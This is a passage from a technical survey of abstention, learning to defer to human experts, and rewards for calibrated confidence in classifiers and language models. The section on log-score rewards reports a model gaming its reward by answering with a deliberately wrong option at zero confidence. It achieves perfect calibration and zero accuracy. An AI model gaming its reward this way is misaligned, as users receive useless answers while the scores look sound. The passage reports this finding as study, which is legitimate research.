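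Their tasks used artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, which let them decide which examples were learnable. In one task, they mislabeled 35% of the maps but none with a strong El Niño. Ordinary networks with a threshold selected about as many El Niño maps as the abstaining networks did, but the abstaining networks classified them more accurately. The gain therefore came from learning the reliable maps better, with less interference from the wrong labels. DeVries and Taylor had to correct for the weak training signal on difficult examples, but that weak signal helps when those examples have wrong labels.

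### An "unknown" label that restrains confidence

Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, returned to the moving target of Self-Adaptive Training and added a weight, β, to the term for abstaining:

−(1 − p)^γ · [t log p + β(1 − t) log p_unknown].

The weight β is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong label, minus the probability of "unknown", with a minimum of 0. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network gives 0.3 to pneumonia, 0.5 to healthy and 0.2 to "unknown". Then β is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and training raises the probability of "unknown". Once "unknown" is more probable than every wrong label, β is 0 and training stops raising its probability. The factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies well.

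Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues wanted well-calibrated label probabilities more than a rule for abstaining. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 network had an ECE of 3.5% and an accuracy of 71.3% when trained with their Socrates loss, compared with 12.2% and 66.1% when trained with Self-Adaptive Training. On SVHN, the two methods were equally accurate, but Self-Adaptive Training had the lower ECE, 0.6% against 2.5%. Because β adjusts automatically, users of the Socrates loss can't set a penalty for abstaining, and the probability of "unknown" isn't tied to how much harm an error would do them.

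### How grading teaches language models to guess

A language model abstains by writing "I don't know", since it has no list of labels to which an abstain option could be added. How often it writes this depends on how its training rewarded that answer.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination traces the problem through two stages of training. The first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, produces some errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks give developers no reason to train it to do so.

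Special tests for hallucination would not change this, OpenAI argues, as long as the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing. It proposes changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would cost

t / (1 − t)

points. The paper gives a penalty of 2 as its example for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two-thirds.

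OpenAI wants the target stated in the question because no single model can score best under every penalty if the penalty is hidden. The higher the penalty for errors, the more cautious a model must be to score best. With a stated target, one model can adjust its answers to score best at every value of t. Testers can check whether it does so by comparing its accuracy and error rates across targets.

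The proposal changes developers' training incentives, but telling an existing model about the penalty may achieve little. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) gave 11 frontier models of the time questions from three benchmarks and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was set at 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, neither rate changed much as the penalty rose, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that abstention has to be part of training.

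### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a training question, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually reward only right answers, which encourages guessing, just as benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong do.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It trained with GRPO, a common method that compares each response's reward with the average for all the responses sampled for the same question. Suppose the model samples one abstention and one wrong answer. If the grader gives −1 to everything except a right answer, both rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so the update favours abstaining.

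The group also gives an estimate of p. If a model answers a question eight times, with three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −1/8, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average. With four right and three wrong, the average is +1/8 and the abstention is below average. Training therefore encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.5, and no one has to label which questions are too hard.

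Wei and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning, an older approach that does need such labels. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled a question "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the labels. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with access to retrieved documents.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
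|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

TruthRL produced about 8 percentage points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, and 29 points fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, but not for a user who doesn't mind errors. The model also had not fully learned the threshold for answering. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts, Llama without documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. It was right on only a third of the questions it answered, although the reward favors answering only when the chance of being right is above one-half.

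Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same rewards as TruthRL, except that the penalty for an error is an adjustable value, λ. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, with penalties from 0 to 20. The task was a logic puzzle in which some islanders always lie, the others always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident enough.

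With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong, although the paper elsewhere reports errors below 2%. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 10, it was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, and it abstained on nearly all the hard puzzles. At λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle, which can't have been the best policy because the copy trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty, while always abstaining scores 0.

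Each copy was suited to error penalties close to the one it had trained with. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The copy trained at λ = 5 scored between 0.55 and 0.66 across the range. OpenAI's proposal has a single model adapt to the penalty stated in each question, but Reinforced Hesitation needs a new training run for each penalty.

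Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstentions to pass puzzles between copies of the model, starting with the most cautious copy and moving to a bolder one whenever a copy abstained. This solved 88.1% of puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts, about the same share as a majority vote over 64 answers from the copy trained without a penalty. A single copy could also try again after abstaining. With up to 64 attempts, the copy trained at λ = 1 solved 92.5% of puzzles, up from 77.5%, while its error rate rose from about 3% to 7%. Roughly four-fifths of its abstentions became right answers. These results come from one small model on puzzles with a definite solution, so they may not apply to questions of fact, where a second attempt adds no knowledge.

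### How often the newest models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. A model that abstained on every question it couldn't answer correctly would score 0%.

The newest models' rates differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest, both 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and an overall score of 67. The overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 57% (12/21).

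On the previous version of the test, which included easier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model before it.

A high rate doesn't prove that a model guesses recklessly, because the test's penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the rate counts only wrong guesses. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

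## Deferring to an expert who can be wrong

In the methods described so far, handing over a case either incurs a fixed penalty or reveals part of the correct answer. But a radiologist who takes over an X-ray can also be wrong, and more often on some kinds of image than on others. Deciding which images to pass on therefore depends on the radiologist's chance of being right on each image as well as the classifier's.

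### The best rule for a fallible expert

Suppose a classifier has a 0.6 chance of being right on one X-ray and a 0.8 chance on another. Under Chow's rule, it would never defer the second while answering the first. But if the radiologist is right on 50% of images like the first and 95% of images like the second, the hospital makes fewer mistakes when the classifier answers the first and the radiologist reads the second.

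Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule by counting the errors of the whole system. A case costs 1 if the classifier decides it wrongly or if the expert decides it wrongly, and 0 otherwise. Let η_i be the probability that label i is correct, and e the probability that the expert is right, both given what the classifier can see. Answering with the likeliest label leads to an error with probability 1 − max η_i, and deferring leads to one with probability 1 − e. The system should therefore defer when

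e ≥ max η_i.

If consulting the expert also adds a penalty d, the classifier should answer when max η_i is above e − d. If the expert is always right, e is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule.

The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history. The rule needs only e, the share of similar-looking images on which the expert is right, so the classifier doesn't need that information.

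### Mixing the losses of model and expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model on the loss of the whole system, which they called learning to defer. They give the example of a model that often misses a rare, unpigmented kind of melanoma. If the doctor misses this kind even more often, the model should answer rather than defer, even when it is unsure.

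Their model outputs a prediction and a probability of deferring, π. The loss for each case is

(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (expert's loss) + π × γ,

where γ is an optional deferral price.

Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they simulated the experts with networks that had extra information. One task used COMPAS, a set of criminal records, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The simulated judge also knew whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which revealed the answer in some cases. The judge was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary model.

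They then made the judge inconsistent by reversing 30% of the decisions on defendants younger than average. The judge was now less accurate overall than the model, yet the best deferring systems were more accurate than either alone. At every deferral rate, they also beat models trained with a fixed penalty for rejection. The deferring systems deferred more often on older defendants, whom the judge assessed reliably, and less often on younger ones.

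Mozannar and Sontag later showed that this kind of loss can lead to the wrong deferral rule. They analysed a version with several labels, in which the loss is the model's log loss when it predicts and 1 for each expert error when it defers. Even with unlimited data, the model's average log loss falls only to the entropy of the label probabilities, −Σ η_i log η_i, rather than to the model's error rate, so the system defers whenever this entropy is at least as high as the expert's error rate.

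For example, if the two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 but the model's error rate is 0.1. The system would defer to an expert whose error rate is 0.2, doubling the number of errors.

In practice, Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite failure, too little deferral. They tested their own implementation on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was always right on k of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest. When k was below 8, the network almost never deferred. Its own loss fell towards zero as it fitted the training images, while the expert's loss stayed the same, so answering always appeared to give the lower loss. When k was 8 or 9, the network deferred somewhat halfway through training but had stopped by the end. They suggest that training the classifier and the deferral rule on different data might help.

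### Deferral as an extra label

Gradient descent can't minimise the error count directly, because the count changes only in jumps. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating "defer" as an extra label, so the outputs for the ordinary labels and "defer" add up to 1.

If the expert got a training case wrong, the only right response is the correct label, y. If the expert got it right, "defer" is a right response too. The loss adds a log loss for each right response:

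L = −log s_y − 1[expert right] · log s_defer,

where s_y and s_defer are the network's outputs, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the network gives 0.5 to pneumonia, 0.2 to healthy and 0.3 to "defer". The loss is 0.69 if the radiologist missed the pneumonia and 1.90 if the radiologist found it. In the second case, the loss would be lowest with 0.5 on pneumonia and 0.5 on "defer".

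Now consider many images that look alike to the network. Label i is correct for a share η_i of them, and the expert is right on a share e, so the average loss is

−Σ η_i log s_i − e log s_defer.

The weights η_i and e add up to 1 + e. Dividing the loss by 1 + e turns them into probabilities without moving the minimum, and leaves an ordinary log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the outputs equal those probabilities:

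s_i = η_i / (1 + e) and s_defer = e / (1 + e).

All the outputs have the same divisor, so the "defer" output is largest exactly when e is at least max η_i. Choosing the largest output therefore gives the best rule. The table shows this for an image whose three labels have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Expert's chance of being right | Output for label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | "Defer" | Decision | Error rate if it answers | Error rate if it defers |
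|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.38 | Answer | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.44 | Defer | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A surrogate loss with this property is Bayes consistent, which means that minimising it with unlimited data and an unrestricted model gives the best possible decisions. The mixed loss is not Bayes consistent, because even at its minimum the decision to defer depends on comparing the expert's error rate with an entropy. Bayes consistency gives no guarantee for a model too simple to represent the best rule, so that case requires a different kind of guarantee.

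The same construction works for abstention with a fixed penalty d. The weight on log s_defer becomes 1 − d in every case, and the network defers when max η_i is at most 1 − d, which matches Chow's rule. This settled an open question, since earlier researchers had failed to find a consistent loss of this kind for more than two labels.

The outputs are not confidences, since the output for label 1 in the table falls from 0.44 to 0.39 when the expert improves, although the label's probability stays at 0.7. Dividing that output by 1 − s_defer recovers the 0.7. The ratio s_defer / (1 − s_defer) recovers e, though in a real network this estimate can exceed 1.

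### The data it needs

Each training case needs an input, the correct label and the expert's decision, which the loss uses only to check whether the expert was right. Nobody has to label how confident the model or the expert should be, but the correct label must come from a better source than the expert, such as a panel of radiologists.

Having an expert label a whole training set is expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag also tested their method with few expert decisions. They used CIFAR10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and simulated an average worker by drawing from these labels. They trained a model on half of these images to predict when the worker would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing decisions for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

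The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the simulated worker alone. The network classified 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A system that used separately trained models of the label and of the worker's reliability was 95.1% accurate, no better than leaving every image to the worker.

### Results with simulated experts

Raghu and colleagues had proposed this approach with separate models in 2019. A developer trains a classifier and a second model that predicts whether the expert will be right, and the system defers when the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's. This is also Bayes consistent, but the classifier can't adapt to the expert and may use much of its capacity on cases the expert will decide anyway.

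Mozannar and Sontag added a weight α on the −log s_y term for cases the expert got right. Setting α below 1 lets the network fit those cases less closely, but the loss is then no longer Bayes consistent. The table shows the whole system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the simulated expert who knows k classes. The network alone was right on 90.5% of images.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone (expected) | Extra label, α = 1 | Extra label, α = 0.5 | Separate models | Mixed loss |
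|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 37% | 91.5% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 55% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| 7 | 73% | 96.5% | 97.1% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| 9 | 91% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% |

Even an expert who was right on only 55% of all images raised the system's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With α = 1, this expert was right on 89% of the images that the network passed to them. Averaged over all values of k from 1 to 10, α = 0.5, the version without Bayes consistency, beat separate models by about 1 point, and α = 1 beat them by about half a point. The advantage over separate models was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, α = 1 reached 70.1% accuracy and separate models reached 62.3%.

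An experiment with linear models showed more clearly why adapting to the expert can help. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 artificial problems, each with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one group. With α = 0, the classifier learned only from cases the expert got wrong, and the system beat separate models by an average of 6.4 points. With α = 1, it only matched them, because a linear classifier trained on both groups may fit neither well.

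The new loss had little advantage over separate models in classifying hate speech. The data set contained 24,783 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. With a simulated expert who was equally reliable on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets, the system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for separate models. The classifier alone reached 88.3% and the expert 89.8%. When the expert was less reliable on the other tweets, separate models were slightly more accurate, at 90.6% compared with 90.4%.

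Combining the classifier with the fair expert also produced a system less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets in the two groups were wrongly flagged. The rates differed by 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert, but by 29 for the system trained with the new loss and 45 for the one that used separate models. Madras and colleagues got fairer decisions from deferral, but they had added a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss.

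The chest X-ray tests covered five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, using CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 images. The simulated radiologist was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. AUROC measures how well the system ranks images with a condition above those without it. The best AUROC at any coverage was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than with separate models, depending on the condition. When the radiologist was right 70% of the time whether or not a device was visible, the advantage shrank to 0.003 to 0.010.

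The method therefore helps most when the expert's reliability varies in a way the network can detect. Most of these simulated experts had sharply defined strengths, such as particular classes or images with a visible device. Real radiologists' mistakes may be harder to predict.

### Deferring around a fixed predictor

Joint training is often impractical when the predictor is a large language model, which can take weeks or months to retrain. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), leave the predictor unchanged and train only a deferral function, which chooses between keeping the predictor's answer and passing the case to one of several experts. With log loss, it minimises

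−1[predictor right] · log s_keep − Σ_j (1 − c_j) · log s_j,

where s_j is the output for deferring to expert j, and c_j is the cost of doing so. In the simplest version, c_j is 0 if the expert is right and 1 if not, and a developer can add a fee for each consultation.

By the same argument as before, the best outputs are proportional to each party's chance of being right. If the predictor has a 0.7 chance of being right and two experts have chances of 0.6 and 0.8, the outputs are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.38, so the case goes to the second expert. But a predictor that has memorised its training set is right on every case in it, so training on those cases would teach the deferral function never to defer. The second stage therefore needs cases on which the predictor still makes mistakes.

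Mao and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier as the predictor and three larger networks as experts. On CIFAR-10, the predictor alone was 70.6% accurate. Accuracy rose to 72.6% with one expert, 75.8% with two and 77.7% with three. When they added a penalty of 0.30 to 0.34 for each deferral, the system with three experts reached only 72.4%, because deferring was worthwhile on fewer images.

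A fixed predictor can't specialise in the cases that the experts find hard. Mao and colleagues describe an earlier method by Okati and colleagues (2021) that lets the predictor specialise. The method alternates between training the predictor on cases where its loss is lower than the human's and training the deferral rule to predict whether the predictor or the human will have the lower loss.

### Routing among several experts or models

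Joint training can also handle several experts, with one "defer" output for each. The extra-label loss adds a log term for every expert who was right. If η_i is the probability of label i and e_j is the probability that expert j is right, the best outputs are each η_i and each e_j divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' probabilities. For example, if three labels have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and two experts are right with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the output for the most likely label is only 0.29. Each added expert shrinks the labels' outputs further, which can leave the classifier undertrained.

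Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, proposed a family of losses that group the right responses together. When the cost of deferring is simply the expert's error, one of these losses simplifies to

1 − s_y − (the sum of s_j over all experts who are right).

This is the probability of an error if the system picks its decision at random, using the network's outputs as probabilities. The loss is zero whenever all the probability is on correct decisions, however it is divided among them, whereas the extra-label loss favors an even split. The random-choice loss is also Bayes consistent and has a further guarantee for some restricted models.

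The tests used two simulated experts, one who knew the first 30% of classes and one who knew the next 30%. On CIFAR-10, the system trained with the new loss was 92.2% accurate, compared with 92.0% and 91.9% for two earlier losses, but its classifier answered only 39% of images itself, versus 67% and 63%. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, the classifier answered 27%, versus 79% and 65%, and system accuracy was again similar. Consulting these experts was free. A hospital that pays for each consultation would probably prefer the earlier losses, unless it included the price in training.

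In two-stage training, Mao, Mohri and Zhong treat the existing predictor as one more expert, so the system learns only which expert should decide each case. They suggest using this method to send a language model's uncertain queries to more specialised models without retraining any of them, but their experiments used only images and artificial data.

In these experiments, each class had one expert who always recognised it, so perfect routing would have scored 100%. On CIFAR-10, the new loss reached 93.3%, compared with 92.9% for the same researchers' 2023 loss. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were only 46.6% and 45.8%. Sending every image to the expert who knew 40% of the classes would have scored about 40%, so routing was still difficult even though the experts' strengths didn't overlap.

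### Experts who come and go

These methods assume a fixed group of experts whose past decisions are available for training. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers cases that arrive one at a time, while the available experts and their accuracy change. Its loss includes only the experts available when each case arrives. After each decision, the system is told only whether the party it chose was right.

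The system can discover that a neglected expert has improved only by consulting that expert again, so it sometimes picks at random among the labels and available experts. When it learns from such a choice, it divides the result by the probability of making that choice, so that rarely chosen options don't count for too little.

Dang and colleagues prove that, for linear models and under certain assumptions, the system's total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore falls to a tenth when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

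The test used 100,000 news articles in four topics and three simulated experts who each knew two topics. Even in the hardest setting, where the experts' availability changed and their knowledge gradually moved to other topics, the experts consulted were usually right. The system chose at random half the time for the first 400 articles and about 3% of the time by the end. Random choices are harmless when sorting news but harder to justify in a hospital, where some of them would be diagnoses.

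Experts may also be too busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that sends queries to a queue of human experts. The researchers assume the experts are always right, so the uncertainty is about whether the model is right. The system can measure the model's confidence by how much several of its answers to the same query agree, and it learns how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

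The best policy defers when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M / c_error,

where c_error is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of deferring one more query, including the extra waiting it causes. This is Chow's rule with a deferral price that depends on the queue. If an error costs 1 and M is 0.1, the system defers an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right. If a longer queue raises M to 0.3, it accepts the same answer.

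The system gets feedback only on queries it defers, and only after an expert has answered them. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it may stop deferring those queries and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which favours deferral until enough expert answers have come in. In a test on medical exam questions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, taking the queue into account lowered the total cost when experts couldn't keep up. It made no difference when experts answered each query before the next one arrived.

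## Scoring the model's own assessment of its answer

A language model trained to abstain under a single fixed penalty for errors suits only users for whom an error does about that much harm. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and state its confidence, so that users can decide later whether to defer. With the same model, a hospital could act on answers with confidence above 0.9 and send the rest to a doctor, while a student revising for a quiz could accept any answer above 0.5.

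A self-assessment loss trains a model to assess its own answer by scoring its stated confidence against whether the answer was right. Nobody has to label how confident the model should have been, because comparing its answer with the correct one in the data set gives an outcome of 1 or 0. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets the best score on average by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

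### An early version: ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a second network trained to assess an already trained image classifier. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. If this probability is above 1/2, no other label can have a higher one, so the classifier is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, some other label must have a higher one, so the classifier is wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, the classifier could be right or wrong.

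ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that a classifier assigns to the true label, because that label is unknown once the classifier is in use. It makes this prediction from the classifier's internal features and is trained with squared error. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so its answers don't change.

Unlike a right-or-wrong target, this target distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, which helps when a classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. Corbière and colleagues measured how well each method detected errors on CIFAR-10, using the area under the precision-recall curve. ConfidNet scored 49.9%, compared with 48.0% for the same network trained on right-or-wrong targets and 45.4% for the classifier's highest probability.

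However, ConfidNet estimates the probability the classifier assigns to the true label, which can differ from the chance that the classifier is right. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 to pneumonia and 0.3 to healthy on a set of similar X-rays, and 70% of them do show pneumonia. The true label has a probability of 0.7 on 70% of the images and 0.3 on the others. ConfidNet's best prediction is the average, 0.58, although the classifier is right 70% of the time. If the confidence were scored against whether the classifier was right, the best prediction would be 0.7.

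### RLCR: a point for being right, minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied outcome scoring to language models that reason before they answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It uses the reward derived earlier from Chow's rule,

v − (q − v)²,

where q is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1.

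If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so answers more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score but a total reward of 0.

### Why a log score can reward wrong answers

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem an equally good choice for the second part of the reward. A right answer would then earn 1 + log q, and a wrong one log(1 − q). Honest reporting is still best for any given answer, but its expected value is now

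p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is p minus the entropy of p. This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns exactly 0, so on any question where the model's best answer has less than a 65% chance of being right, it can earn more by giving nonsense.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log score |
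|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let a right answer earn a bonus B, and subtract a proper score S(q, v), for which lower is better. An honest confidence is then best whatever the size of B. But a better answer is sure to earn at least as much as a worse one only if

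S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ B for every p from 0 to 1.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the score gets worse if an answer given at confidence p turns out right instead of wrong, so the bonus must be at least as large as this amount. For the Brier score it is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For log loss it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. At a confidence of 0.01, for example, being right worsens the score by 4.6, which is more than a bonus of 1 can offset. No finite bonus is large enough for every p, though a larger bonus limits the problem to answers with a smaller chance of being right.

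Damani and colleagues checked this with an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Its instructions also let it answer −1 with a confidence of 0, though −1 was always wrong. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it soon answered −1 on nearly every question, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero.

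On real questions, the log score did much less harm. A model trained with it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues think that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. The instructions probably mattered too, since those for the artificial task described the option of giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model can only learn a strategy that it tries, and a model answering ordinary questions may rarely try this one.

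### RLCR on its training task and beyond it

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score.

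The researchers compared RLCR with a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict when that model's answers were right. The other tasks in the table are six question sets on general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense, none of which were used in training.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
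|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9. With an AUROC of 0.50, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about 1 percentage point and made the confidence informative. The MIT EECS news article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the other tasks, the error fell by a little over half, and an ECE of 0.21 is still high for applying Chow's rule directly.

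Averages also hide differences between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where the models were right about 90% of the time, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because it was equally confident in all its answers.

The results were closer when Damani and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. RLCR and the right-or-wrong reward reached almost the same accuracy, 72.7% and 72.9%, and RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But the separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR's main advantage over the classifier on these problems is that it needs one large model instead of two.

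A short warm-up, in which the model imitated 500 analyses by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78. It also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the instructions telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

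Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without its analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. The method also worked on two other small models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

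They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31. The abstention reward only trains a model to judge whether p, the probability that its answer is right, is above 0.5, so the model has no reason to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. Training never scored the model's stated confidence, so the ECE does not measure how well it abstained.

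Confidence scores can also help choose among several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled repeated answers from the RLCR model and weighted each vote by its confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a majority vote. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on less familiar tasks, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

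### Rewarding Doubt: betting on a fixed answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score to train the model's confidence but not its choice of answer. The paper describes confidence as a bet, in which a more confident model gains more if it is right and loses more if it is wrong. For a stated confidence q, the reward is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong.

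Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 if the answer is right and loses 1.61 if it is wrong. The larger bet is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 0.73. The calibration proof applies the same reasoning to every possible change in q. The expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum.

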